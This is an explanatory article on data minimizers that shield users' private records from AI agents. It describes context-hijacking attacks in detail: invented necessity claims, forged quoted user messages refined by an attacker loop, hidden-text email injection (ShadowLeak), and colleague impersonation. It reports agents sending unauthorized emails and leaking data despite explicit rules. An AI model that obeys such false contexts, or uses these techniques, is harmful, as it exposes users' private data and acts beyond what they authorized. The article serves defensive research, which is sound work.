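# Manipulating data minimizers with false task context

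## Agents, private records and the minimizer between them

A data minimizer is a component that decides which of a user's private records an AI agent may see for a given task. It sits between the agent and the user's vault, which stores all of those records. Agents need a minimizer because they deal with outsiders, who may try to get more information from an agent than the task requires.

*Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agent systems (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), describes an agent as a language model that reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the result and repeats these steps until the task is done. Many of the actions are calls to tools, such as a calendar, a mailbox, a payment service or another company's agent. Muse, which Meta introduced in September 2026, can send emails, book travel and make payments on a person's behalf, according to *Meta introduces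 Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026). Companies that sell services to users are automating too. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants, so a user's agent may now deal with another agent where it once filled in a web form.

### What the agent holds and what it must give away

An agent that plans a trip is of little use if it has to ask its user for every date and preference, so it has access to the user's data. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) lists calendar entries, contact details, financial records, health information and preferences that build up over time as the data a typical assistant can access. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task needs, so a misdirected agent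 can reach far more data than its current task requires.

The counterparty (the outside person, service or agent with which the user's agent deals) needs some of the user's records, so they can't all be withheld. A hotel booking, for example, requires dates and a location. *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (Chaudhuri, 2025) reported that agents leak sensitive information the task does not call for, and that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, are an ineffective remedy. One such leak occurred in a travel-booking test in *Maris* (2025), where separate agents handled planning, flights, hotels and analytics. The hotel agent ended up with the customer's passport number, date of birth, nationality and frequent flyer number, none of which the hotel booking required.

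As a running example, suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight and a hotel for four days in Lisbon next month, on dates when the user is free and at a price the user can afford. The counterparty is the booking agent of an online travel company that sells both. The vault has eight fields.

| Field in the vault | What the booking needs from it |
|---|---|
| Full name | The exact value |
| Passport number | The exact value, for the flight |
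| Home address | The departure city |
| Calendar | The free dates |
| Bank records | A price range |
| Past trips | Nothing |
| Medication list | Nothing |
| Employer | Nothing |

The rows follow the categories that *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) uses to sort user data in a benchmark of conversations between agents. Some data is unrelated to the task, such as an employer's details in holiday planning. Some is useful but should be shared only in less detail. Data that is related to the task but unnecessary is harder to judge. The paper's example is the dates of past trips, which a travel company could plausibly want but doesn't need for the booking.

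### Contextual integrity

Judging that the agent should share the passport number but withhold the medication list requires an account of what makes a disclosure proper. Most work on the privacy of agents takes this account from the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum, whose *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) proposed that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. On this view, a priest who repeats a confession violates privacy, while a tenant who shows a landlord proof of income loses none.

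*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), the later statement of the theory, describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject of the information, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. Consent is the familiar example of such a condition, and others are legal duty, confidentiality, reciprocity and sale.

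In the Lisbon booking, the user's agent is the sender, the travel company's agent is the recipient, the user is the subject, the passport number is the information type, and the transmission principle is that the company asks for the number to issue a ticket. The flow would be improper if the recipient were a hotel that has no use for the number, or if the principle were resale for advertising. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a postal address is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request.

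Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five parameters. In large survey experiments, she and Kirsten Martin found that people attend to every parameter, and that when a description omits one, different people interpret it differently. A request to book a trip names a destination and perhaps a company, but seldom the conditions under which the company may have the traveller's data. Someone has to supply those conditions, and the counterparty is usually willing to do so.

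Whether a piece of personal data is appropriate to share often depends on the task. In *AirGapAgent*, a paper that proposes an agent with an isolated minimizer, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) took 26 fields of personal data and eight tasks, including booking a restaurant table and answering a social worker's questions before a visit. They had a language model, Gemini Ultra, label each field as appropriate or inappropriate to share in each task, and then inspected the labels by hand. Six fields were appropriate in no task: ethnicity, address, social security number, driver's licence number, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. The other twenty were each appropriate in some tasks but not in all.

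A few of the labels look strange. For example, the model marked vacation preferences as proper to share before a job interview, on the grounds that an employer needs certainty when scheduling shifts. The researchers found this plausible and concluded that a task must be described very specifically for the labels to match what users expect. The example also suggests that a language model can easily produce a reason why a fact is relevant, even when nobody is pressing it to.

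The theory should be applied here with caution, because Nissenbaum explicitly refuses to equate privacy with secrecy or data minimization. She asks whether a flow of information is appropriate, and an appropriate flow may include more than the task requires. A traveller might be glad for the hotel to know that the trip is for a wedding anniversary, though the booking does not require it. A minimizer with a strict instruction would withhold that detail. It enforces one norm, that only necessary data should move, which suits dealings with strangers better than the rest of social life.

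### The minimizer as a function

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) defines data minimization as the requirement to collect, use or share only necessary personal information. In ordinary commerce, what counts as necessary depends on the purpose the company states, and companies prefer broad purposes such as "improving services". An agent has a narrower purpose, the task its user has just given it.

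Bagdasarian and colleagues turn this into a function. Write *t* for the task description, the statement of what the user wants done. Write *U* for the vault, a set of pairs that each join a field name to a value, such as (employer, Acme Ltd). Write *d* for the privacy directive, a standing instruction on how freely to share, such as "share only what the goal needs". The directive is a deliberate simplification: it replaces the full body of social norms, which nobody knows how to write down. The minimizer *M* then computes

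*M*(*t*, *U*, *d*) = *U*<sub>min</sub>

where *U*<sub>min</sub>, the minimized set, is the part of the vault that the agent receives. When the counterparty asks a question *q*, the agent works out its reply from *q*, *t* and *U*<sub>min</sub>. It never sees the rest of *U*. The question *q* does not appear among the inputs of *M*, and the protective value of the design depends on that absence.

*M* can release a field that the task does not need, which exposes that field to any trick that works on the agent. It can also withhold a field that the task needs, which may make the booking fail. Tightening the directive reduces the first kind of error but risks more of the second.

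In this definition *M* keeps or drops whole pairs, which is already a problem in the Lisbon example, where the booking needs a departure city but the vault contains a street address. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore argue for a filter that rewrites values before passing them on, so that an address becomes "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". Real records are even harder to filter because few people store their information as neat pairs. One synthetic email in the benchmark by Gomaa and colleagues describes what a couple wants in a first home. It includes the number of bedrooms, which an estate agent needs, but also mentions both salaries, a fertility appointment and a father's promotion. A minimizer that can only keep or drop the whole email must either reveal these private details or withhold the number of bedrooms.

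A simple table of permitted fields for each task could also serve as *M*, and persuasion would have no effect on it. Bagdasarian and colleagues rejected this option because someone would have to extend the table for every new task and every new kind of data, and free text such as email has no fixed fields to list. *Say Something Else*, a 2026 paper on contextual privacy, takes a similar view of fixed rules, noting that the same detail may suit a close friend, carry risk with a manager and be unnecessary in a housing exchange. *M* is therefore usually a language model, which can read a task in plain words and judge what it calls for. However, a language model offers no formal guarantee about its judgments, and it bases them on text, which an adversary can also write.

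### Where a filter can sit

The minimizer filters the data before the agent sees any of it. Designers have also put filters at two other points, and the three positions differ in how much of the counterparty's writing reaches the filter.

A minimizer that filters in advance must predict what the counterparty will legitimately need from the task description alone. If the airline requires a field that the user didn't mention, the agent won't have it. The advantage is that the filtering decision is made before the counterparty writes anything, so the counterparty's messages can't influence it.

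A filter at each request makes better-informed decisions, because each decision is based on exactly what the other side is asking for. The baseline agent that Bagdasarian and colleagues built for comparison works this way. It has the whole vault in its prompt and, for every question, reasons about whether an answer would be appropriate before answering or refusing. A form-filling assistant described in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) is more methodical, writing down the actors, the data type and the purpose of a flow before it decides whether to share each field. But the question is the only thing an adversary controls completely, and in both designs it enters the reasoning that decides what to disclose.

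The last position is on the agent's outgoing messages, where a checker can block or rewrite what the agent is about to send. *ToolMinimize* (2026) takes this approach, auditing and rewriting an agent's tool calls. Such a filter can catch an agent that volunteers too much unprompted. Abdelnabi and colleagues object that the filter's context already contains the counterparty's messages, so it is subject to the same influence that shaped the agent's reply. A checker that reads only the finished message is less exposed but not wholly safe, because an agent that has accepted a false reason for sending the medication list may well repeat that reason in the message. An outgoing filter also has to cover every route by which data can escape. Lahjouji and Colaco list routes other than the final answer, including database queries, tool arguments, stored memory and messages to other agents.

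A careful system might use all three positions. Only the filter that runs in advance can decide without reading anything the counterparty wrote, and only if the designer keeps the counterparty's text out of the task description and the vault.

### What the adversary knows and may do

Claims about protection mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. Bagdasarian and colleagues assume that the attacker is the counterparty, and that it knows the user's task and the agent's design, including the model architecture, the opening prompt and the privacy directive. It also knows the names of the fields in the vault but not their values, so it can ask for the medication list by name without knowing what the user takes. It does not have the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and it cannot alter the agent's design, the task or the field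 names. It can attack only by writing to the agent, but it can write anything.

The adversary succeeds if it obtains a value that is private for the task. A refusal, a wrong answer or an invented answer counts as a successful defence. The user, the task description and the vault are assumed to be trustworthy. The paper allows the adversary one question and one answer, which its authors regard as the hardest setting for an attacker. Gomaa and colleagues also restrict the attacker to language but allow a conversation of many turns.

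Assuming that the attacker knows the field names is a small concession in practice, since anyone can guess that a personal vault contains an address, a calendar and some health information.

An outsider who can write anything to an agent can also write instructions. Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model reads to change what the model does. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outsider's words all reach the model as text in one prompt, and the model can't reliably treat only some of that text as commands. Abdelnabi and colleagues trace the early work to Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and to Greshake and colleagues in 2023, who showed that instructions in outside data could override the user's own. One family of defences treats the user's query as trusted, fixes the agent's actions in advance and treats everything retrieved later only as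 data. This is poorly suited to a booking conversation, where the agent is supposed to respond to what the travel company asks.

An adversary can seek private data without issuing orders, and may get it without lying. Bagdasarian and colleagues distinguish a counterparty that merely asks for private data, such as a restaurant that wants to know a diner's relationship status, from one that falsifies the circumstances, which they call context hijacking. In the Lisbon booking, the travel company's agent would be merely asking if it requested the medication list without giving a reason. The request might be malicious, or the company's form might simply ask for more than it needs. An agent that understands ordinary norms well should decline, so the request tests that understanding.

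Suppose the company's agent adds that the airline must review every passenger's medicines before it can issue a ticket. If that were true, sending the list might be appropriate. The agent holding the list usually cannot check the claim, and knowing the norms better would not help, because an agent that believes the claim and sends the list has applied a reasonable norm to a situation that does not exist.

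## How a false context makes private data look necessary

With its invented airline requirement, the travel company's agent can get the medication list without ever asking the user's agent to break a rule.

### Replacing the true context

Bagdasarian and colleagues write the context of a request as a pair, *c* = (*q*, *t*), where *q* is the counterparty's question and *t* is the task description. Take an agent *A* that holds the whole vault *U*, and let *u* be the medication list. The trip to Lisbon can go ahead without the list, so in the true context the agent should give nothing:

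*A*(*q*, *t*, *U*) = ∅

The adversary cannot change *t* or *U*, but it writes the question. It replaces *q* with *q*\*, which asks for the same list and adds the story about the airline. The agent reads *q*\* and *t* together, concludes that it is in a different context *c*\*, and answers accordingly:

*A*(*q*\*, *t*, *U*) = *u*

Sending the list would be right if *c*\* were the true context, so the paper warns that even a perfectly aligned agent may share it.

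An adversary can also use contextual integrity. To get the medication list, it can look for settings where people properly share such a list, such as a doctor's appointment, and then for a claim that would make the current conversation seem like one of them. Bagdasarian and colleagues automated this search by having a language model invent a convincing reason why a given task required a given field. The model was allowed to make up circumstances, consent or encryption, and it produced reasons that agents accepted.

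The false context doesn't have to be plausible. In the paper's best-known example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the restaurant's side announces an alien invasion and says that the user must reveal their age to save the Earth. In one of the two replies the researchers print, the agent reasons that the goal is now to protect the Earth and that revealing an age is a small sacrifice, so doing so follows the norm of sharing only what the goal needs. In the other, the agent refuses and calls the question a likely scam. The question also explicitly told the agent to ignore privacy norms, so it combines a false context with an ordinary prompt injection, but the agent that gave in used the context to justify its decision.

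### Jailbreaks and phishing

Context hijacking resembles a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks also rely on a false setting, such as presenting a dangerous request as research for a novel. The model can disregard that setting, because developers want it to withhold a bomb recipe whatever the story. But whether an agent should share a private field depends on the context. The medication list should go to the user's doctor, and even the social security number, which was improper to share in all eight tasks of the 2024 study, belongs on a tax return. An agent could avoid hijacking by disregarding context, but it would then be useless for most of its work.

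Bagdasarian and colleagues conclude that hijacking is easier for an attacker than jailbreaking and harder to defend against, because there is always some context in which disclosure is correct. They also expect jailbreak defences to work less well against hijacking, since those defences are built to refuse in every context. They argue this from the structure of the two problems, and their experiments include no jailbreaks for comparison.

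Phishing is a closer comparison. A phisher writes to a bank's customers about a suspicious payment and asks them to confirm their account details. Customers who comply are acting sensibly given what they believe. They have some protection because they can call the bank to check, whereas the 2024 agent had to answer a single question with no way to check anything first.

### One message against an agent that holds the vault

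To measure the attack, Bagdasarian and colleagues put single questions to their baseline agent, which holds a synthetic user's whole profile. Half the questions were plain requests for one field, and the other half added a reason that Gemini had written to justify sharing. The agent chose among the true value, two false values and a refusal.

The privacy score is the share of improper questions for which the agent did not give the true value. The utility score is the share of proper questions that it answered correctly. The scores below are for agents without a minimizer on the easier part of the data, which has 20 fields and six tasks.

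| Model | Privacy, plain question | Privacy, hijacking question | Utility, plain question | Utility, hijacking question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 74.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 79.6% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 87.1% | 96.4% |

One message made GPT-4 disclose more than two thirds of the values it should have protected. On the full data, which adds six harder fields and two harder tasks, Gemini Ultra's score fell from 88.5% to 33.1%. When the agent had to answer in its own words, the score still fell from about 90% to 31%, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the drop.

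Utility scores also rose. Without a stated reason, GPT-4 refused or missed about a fifth of the questions it should have answered. When the request included an invented reason, GPT-4 answered all of them, and Gemini Pro changed in the same way. The invented reason apparently made these agents more willing to answer in general, whether or not they should have.

All four models are now old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the Mistral version from February 2024, and both Gemini models are version 1.0. So the size of the drop is a poor guide to how a current agent would handle the same questions.

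### A similar claim put to newer models

The closest later test is in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, from August 2026. The researchers asked an agent to draft the details of a product offer. Its prompt contained an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, none of which the agent was supposed to pass on. In most sessions, the prompt also contained a memo from an untrusted source that presented those four fields as required. The mildest memo asked for age information. The strongest cited an override from a compliance lead and told the agent to fill in the fields even if other instructions said to omit them.

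Five models from DeepSeek and Anthropic each went through 24 sessions. Half of the 120 sessions leaked at least one protected value, and those sessions leaked an average of 3.25 of the four protected values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked most often, in 75.0% of its sessions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 least often, in 20.8%. Haiku's figure probably understates how often it leaks, because ten of its 24 responses contained no tool call that the researchers could score and were counted as sessions without a leak.

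The researchers also varied the privacy instructions. With no visible rule, the agents leaked in 66.7% of sessions. The strictest version named the four fields, prohibited their use for this purpose and recipient, and was written to override any memo. It lowered the rate to 26.7%. With that version, neither DeepSeek model leaked, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

The test was small, with one session for each combination of model, memo and policy. Four of each model's sessions had no memo, only empty slots for the fields, so the overall rates mix the effect of the false claim with an agent's ordinary tendency to fill in a form. The researchers captured the tool calls on their own machine, so nothing reached an outside recipient. But the test shows that the basic trick, which worked on models in 2024, still works on some 2026 agents. They will copy out private data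 because a document describes it as mandatory, even when their instructions explicitly forbid it.

### Three ways to make a forbidden flow look allowed

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) offers an account that covers contexts as different as an alien invasion and a compliance memo. Its starting example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, so whether the agent should trust it depends on whether the approval happened. An agent that ignored all such statements would also ignore genuine approvals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore treat prompt injection as a violation of contextual integrity, and they extend that theory from disclosures to actions in general. In their version, the sender is whoever originated the request for the action.

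The first kind of attack gives a false value for one of the flow's parameters. In the Lisbon booking, the company's agent is trying to get the medication list and could falsify four of the five parameters to do so.

| Parameter | True value | False value that would justify the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of the request | The travel company | The user, in a forged earlier message |
| Recipient | The travel company | The airline's medical staff |
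| Information type | A health record | A routine booking detail |
| Transmission principle | The company wants the list | A legal duty, or the user's consent |

In the second kind, the adversary leaves these facts unchanged and argues that the norm should give way. Nissenbaum's theory allows a settled norm to give way when a different flow would better serve the interests of the people affected, wider ethical values or the purposes of the setting. Without claiming anyone's permission, the company's agent might argue that a traveller who falls ill abroad will need help quickly, and that a caring assistant would send the list now.

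The third kind mixes an allowed flow with a forbidden one. The company's agent asks for the passport number and the medication list in the same message and says both are needed to complete the booking. Because the passport request is proper, the user's agent may approve the medication request too.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested each kind on agents that handle email. They counted how often an agent sent an email its user had not authorized, not how often a minimizer released a private record. Many of the unauthorized emails only confirmed a meeting or a training course and revealed almost nothing. The experiments are relevant to minimizers because the agents made the same kind of mistake, accepting someone else's account of what the user permits.

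### Forged permission

For the first kind, the researchers built a loop of three models. The target was an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for a simple task such as a summary of the inbox. The attacker, a second copy of Sonnet 4.6, wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply. A judge model then determined from the assistant's response whether it had taken the claimed permission as the user's own words or as a stranger's assertion, and advised the attacker on the next attempt. The attacker could not use standard prompt injection phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. For each of 150 scenarios, it had three independent runs of up to 15 emails.

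The loop succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails from the researchers' original dataset, which claimed permission but had not gone through the loop. The attacker rarely needed all its attempts, and its first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

Most successful emails included a forged message from the user. Email threads normally quote earlier messages below the new one, and anybody can type a paragraph that looks like a quoted message. The assistant had no way to check where the paragraph came from. One of the paper's examples shows how the attacker refined the forgery. The user had asked for a summary of messages about staff training, and the sender wanted written confirmation that the user's team had attended.

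1. In the original email, the sender reported that a colleague in compliance had cleared the assistant to reply. The assistant told its user that it had received no such instruction and sent nothing.
2. The attacker moved the permission into a forged message from the user, which mentioned that an assistant handled routine acknowledgments. The assistant now treated the permission as real and offered to send the confirmation, but still waited for approval.
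3. A vaguer forgery, about automating standard personnel matters, did worse. The assistant decided that a formal audit record was not a standard matter and left it to the user.
4. The last forgery named training confirmations specifically, and the sender added that other department heads had already replied. The assistant sent the confirmation.

The assistant reasoned sensibly throughout. It checked who had given permission and whether that permission covered the action, and the attacker supplied whatever the last check had found missing. Other successful emails used a forged message dated after a genuine restriction, so that the user seemed to have changed their mind.

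Some features of the test favoured the attacker. The attacker had the assistant's system prompt, and the researchers had told it that an assistant trusts the user's quoted words more than a sender's report of them. The assistant's instructions were to send replies directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. The attacker also read every response, which a stranger writing to someone's inbox usually can't do.

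That last advantage may matter less than it seems. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails from the loop and sent them unchanged to assistants running on other models. The success rate was 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. Unlike a phisher, who has no copy of the victim to practise on, an attacker could therefore test emails in private against one model and then send the best one to a user of another.

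Sonnet 4.6 almost never accepted the plain, unrefined claim of permission to send an email in the original emails, yet it leaked in three quarters of its sessions in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, where the researchers did not refine the memos against it either. The two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. A plausible explanation is that the agent treats sending an email as a separate act that needs authorization, but treats filling in one more field as part of its existing task. If so, requests for extra data during a booking are more dangerous than requests to send an email.

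### Arguments without forged permission

To test the second kind of attack, the researchers barred the attacker from inventing quotations, policies or earlier agreements. It could only appeal to considerations such as the harm of delay, the user's reputation or what a good assistant ought to do. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The loop reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2, even though the assistant had instructions this time to check with the user when in doubt.

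In one successful run, the user had asked for a summary of messages about conferences. An organizer wrote that the user might lose a place on a panel without a quick confirmation, and the assistant only summarized the message. A later email added that the user was in sessions all day, which gave the assistant a reason not to wait, and it offered to reply. It sent the confirmation after the attacker supplied the finished text and described the task as exactly what assistants are for.

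Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the 79.0% as a qualitative result because the attacker often broke its rules by claiming that the user had agreed. The category is also imprecise, because the rules prohibited false permission but not other false facts. The statement that the user was busy all day, for example, is a factual claim that the assistant couldn't check.

A failed run suggests that an argument can sometimes work better than a false claim of permission. The attacker had nearly persuaded an assistant to confirm a room booking by stressing how little time remained. When it then mentioned an arrangement that the user had supposedly set up, the assistant replied that it had no record of one and became more cautious. A plea about losing a meeting room doesn't raise the question of whether the user gave permission as directly as a claim of permission does.

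### Two requests in one message

The mixed-flow test had no attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email to the user and asked for two things: an internal job that the user had already delegated, such as updating a record, and a reply to the outsider, which the user had not approved. In one scenario, a paralegal asked a general counsel's assistant to update the status of a patent matter and also to tell an outside law firm that its contract wording was acceptable.

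The assistants nearly always did the internal job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. Nobody had lied to the assistants or pressured them. The two requests arrived together from a trusted colleague, and the assistants treated permission for one as permission for the other.

The researchers then had the user state that any external communication needed the user's approval. Violations disappeared for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 and fell to 12% for GPT-5.2. An explicit boundary, such as a privacy directive, is clearly worth having, but nobody argued against it in this test. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, where the untrusted memo contradicted the rule, Sonnet 4.6 still leaked in four of its six sessions under the strictest policy.

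### False claims against working agents

Security companies have shown that similar claims work outside benchmarks. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis built an email agent on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, and tested it with four phishing simulations, described in its *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026). The attacker succeeded by posing as a colleague, a false claim about who would receive the data. According to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*, the agent handed over cloud credentials, database connection details and an export of 247 customer records without verifying who was asking. All the data was fake.

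The same agent caught fake gift-card links and malicious applications that asked for access to its account. A bad link contains some evidence of the attack, such as an unfamiliar address, but a message from someone posing as a colleague may contain nothing unusual, so the agent would have to look elsewhere to find out who sent it.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an earlier attack on a commercial product, Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that gathers material for several minutes and then writes a report. Radware, a security company, reported the attack to OpenAI in June 2025. Users could connect Deep Research to their Gmail accounts. In Radware's demonstration, the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. One of those emails came from the attacker and contained instructions that the sender could hide from a human reader, for example as white text on a white background.

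The attacker mainly claimed that the report had to include the employee's compliance status. To get it, the agent supposedly had to submit the employee's name and address to a company lookup service, which was really the attacker's server. To counter likely objections, the attacker added in the email that the assistant had full authorization, that the information was public anyway, and that encoding it before submission would keep it secure. In contextual integrity terms, the attacker falsified the transmission principle, the recipient and the information type. The lookup also fit the task, since the user had asked for everything relevant to the new employee.

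In earlier, simpler versions of the attack, the agent refused to send the data to an outside address, both when the email asked openly and when it claimed that the user had requested the transfer. Radware found it relatively easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, but harder to get the agent to open a suspicious address with personal data in it. The final email combined its false claims with direct orders to keep trying. Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but does not state how many it ran. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and acknowledged it on September 3.

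In both demonstrations, the attacker only had to send an email to a mailbox that the agent was already reading for its user. The same agent that read the false claim also had access to the private data.

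## The air-gapped minimizer: design and test results

AirGapAgent keeps the vault away from the model that reads the counterparty's messages. Bagdasarian and colleagues split the work between two language models, the minimizer and a conversational agent that talks to the counterparty and holds only what the minimizer released. The name comes from networking, where an air gap is a physical break between two systems that data can cross only on a device someone carries over. AirGapAgent's break is logical, so the same model can play both parts on the same machine, as long as nothing the counterparty writes enters the minimizer's prompt.

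### The base context and the bound on a hijack

A task often settles most of what an agent will need before anyone asks for it. A person who wants a table for dinner will probably have to give a phone number, whichever restaurant it is. The paper calls the information available at that point the base context, *c*<sub>0</sub> = (*t*, *U*), which contains only the task description and the vault. A hijack falsifies the full context, *c* = (*q*, *t*), which includes the counterparty's question. The minimizer *M* works only from the base context and the privacy directive *d*, and the conversational agent *A* answers from the minimized set *U*<sub>min</sub>. If *A*<sub>gap</sub> stands for the whole arrangement,

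*A*<sub>gap</sub>(*q*, *t*, *U*) = *A*(*q*, *t*, *M*(*t*, *U*, *d*))

The question *q* is an input to *A* but not to *M*, so *U*<sub>min</sub> stays the same whatever the adversary writes. Security researchers call this property noninterference: changing the adversary's input cannot change a given output. The output it protects here is the minimized set. The agent's reply has no such protection, and a false context can influence it as easily as before. But for any field outside *U*<sub>min</sub>, and for every hijacking question *q*\*,

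*A*(*q*\*, *t*, *U*<sub>min</sub>) = ∅

because the agent does not have the value. At worst, the adversary gets everything in *U*<sub>min</sub>.

In the Lisbon booking, the minimizer reads the user's request and should release the name, passport number, home address, calendar and bank records. The user's agent may still accept the claim that the airline needs the medication list, but it has no list to send. If a conversation reveals a real need for a withheld field, only the user can approve its release.

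The bound assumes that the adversary does not influence the task description or the vault, an assumption the experiments did not test. It also does not determine how large *U*<sub>min</sub> is. A minimizer that released the whole vault every time would satisfy the same equations without protecting anyone, so the design's value depends on how well a language model can judge relevance.

### How the two models decide

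The minimizer selects fields using two prompts. The first contains the task description, the directive and a list of the field names, with an instruction to answer yes or no for each field and give a short reason. The second contains those decisions and the actual values, with an instruction to copy out the permitted values.

Since the model selects fields by name, its selection can't depend on their contents. A restaurant can use information about a diner's peanut allergy but not about a penicillin allergy, and both are listed under "allergies".

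The conversational agent uses the same prompts as the baseline agent, so it still judges each question before answering. A private field therefore reaches the counterparty only if the minimizer passes it to the agent and the agent then decides to share it.

Bagdasarian and colleagues print one complete run, in which the task is to answer a social worker's questions about depression before a visit. The minimizer released 13 of the 26 fields. Most of its reasons were sensible, such as that medications can affect mood. It also released the email address "for contact purposes", a reason no adversary had supplied. The researchers separately had four models label that field for the same task, and all four marked it as improper to share.

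### Synthetic users and machine-made labels

The researchers tested the design on 20 invented people. Gemini Ultra wrote their profiles in stages, starting with basic details meant to follow US census distributions and then adding health and lifestyle details to fit. Pairing each of the 26 fields with each of the eight tasks gave 208 field-task pairs, or 4,160 questions across the 20 profiles. The researchers asked each question in multiple-choice and open-ended form, each with and without a hijacking reason, for a total of 16,640 test items.

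The comparison of four models uses the easier subset, where it is clearer what is private. The more detailed results come from the full set.

Gemini Ultra's labels of what is proper to share were very stable. Over 25 repetitions, the model changed its answer on only one of 208 pairs of information and task (family medical history when booking a flu vaccination). Consistent labels can still be wrong, or differ from those of other reasonable judges. When Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and Mistral Large labelled the same pairs, all four models agreed on 153 and split evenly on 19.

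In one case, the four models split evenly on whether a restaurant recommender should learn that the user smokes. GPT-4 and Mistral Large labeled this relevant because it could help the recommender choose a place with a smoking area, while the two Gemini models labeled it irrelevant. The researchers read the reasoning behind the split decisions and found both sides logical. The scoring still counts every departure from Gemini Ultra's labels as an error, which gives Gemini Ultra an advantage when it is tested. The evaluation did not include real users' preferences.

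### Results for four models

The table gives AirGapAgent's privacy and utility scores on the easier subset with multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Privacy, plain question | Privacy, hijacking question | Utility, plain question | Utility, hijacking question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.6% | 92.0% | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% | 88.9% |
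| Mistral Large | 95.7% | 90.9% | 83.2% | 89.6% |

Isolation helped all four models enormously. Under attack, GPT-4, the weakest of them, went from 31.4% without a minimizer to 86.8% with one.

Gemini Ultra's half-point drop on the easier subset is within the margin of error, and the paper's abstract describes the attack as ineffective based on this result. That description fits the easier subset better than the full data, where Gemini Ultra's privacy score fell from 96.8% to 93.2%. GPT-4's score fell by 10.2 points even on the easier subset.

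The loss of utility also varied by model. On plain questions, adding the minimizer reduced Gemini Ultra's utility from 98.9% to 88.7%, but GPT-4's only from 79.6% to 78.9%. GPT-4 already left many proper questions unanswered, so most of the minimizer's omissions apparently did not lower its utility further.

The attack makes those omissions easier to see. A hijacked agent that holds the whole vault answers nearly all proper questions, so when a hijacked AirGapAgent fails to answer one, the most likely reason is that the minimizer withheld the field. Dividing each model's utility under attack with the minimizer by its utility under attack without one suggests that the minimizers withheld roughly 7% to 17% of the fields the tasks needed, and about 11% for GPT-4.

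These scores are for single questions, and the study did not measure task completion. The Lisbon booking needs information from five fields. If a minimizer missed 11% of needed fields at random, it would pass on all five only about 56% of the time. Real omissions are unlikely to be random, since a model will seldom omit the name on a flight booking. The rate is therefore probably higher.

### Why an attack the minimizer never reads still lowers privacy

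The minimizer selects the same fields whether or not there is an attack. The attack changes only how likely the agent is to disclose private fields that the minimizer released by mistake.

In the social worker task, Gemini Ultra's minimizer withheld only 76.5% of the private fields, the lowest share of the eight tasks. With plain questions, the system as a whole still protected 98.5% of private values, because the agent itself withheld nearly all of the private fields that the minimizer had let through. A convincing false context removes much of this second protection.

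Bagdasarian and colleagues do not calculate the combined effect, but their published figures for Gemini Ultra on the full data allow a rough check. Let *k* be the share of private fields that the minimizer wrongly releases, and *h* the share of private fields that a hijacked agent discloses when it holds them. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the share that leaks is

*k* × *h*

The minimizer withheld 89.6% of private fields, so *k* is 10.4%. The hijacked baseline agent, which held everything, protected 33.1%, so *h* is 66.9%. The product of *k* and *h* is 7.0%, very close to the 6.8% that leaked according to the reported privacy score of 93.2%.

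Independence here means that the agent is no more likely to disclose a wrongly released field than any other private field. That assumption fails when there is no attack. The baseline agent then discloses 11.5% of private fields, so the expected leak from the same calculation is 1.2%. The reported leak is 3.2%, which implies that the air-gapped agent disclosed about 31% of the fields its minimizer had wrongly released.

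The two filters probably fail together because they are the same model making nearly the same decision. If the model classifies an email address as necessary for a social worker when it acts as the minimizer, it will tend to do the same when it acts as the agent. A second filter built this way therefore adds less protection than you would expect from its own error rate. Under attack the overlap matters less, because the false reason leads the agent to disclose most fields anyway.

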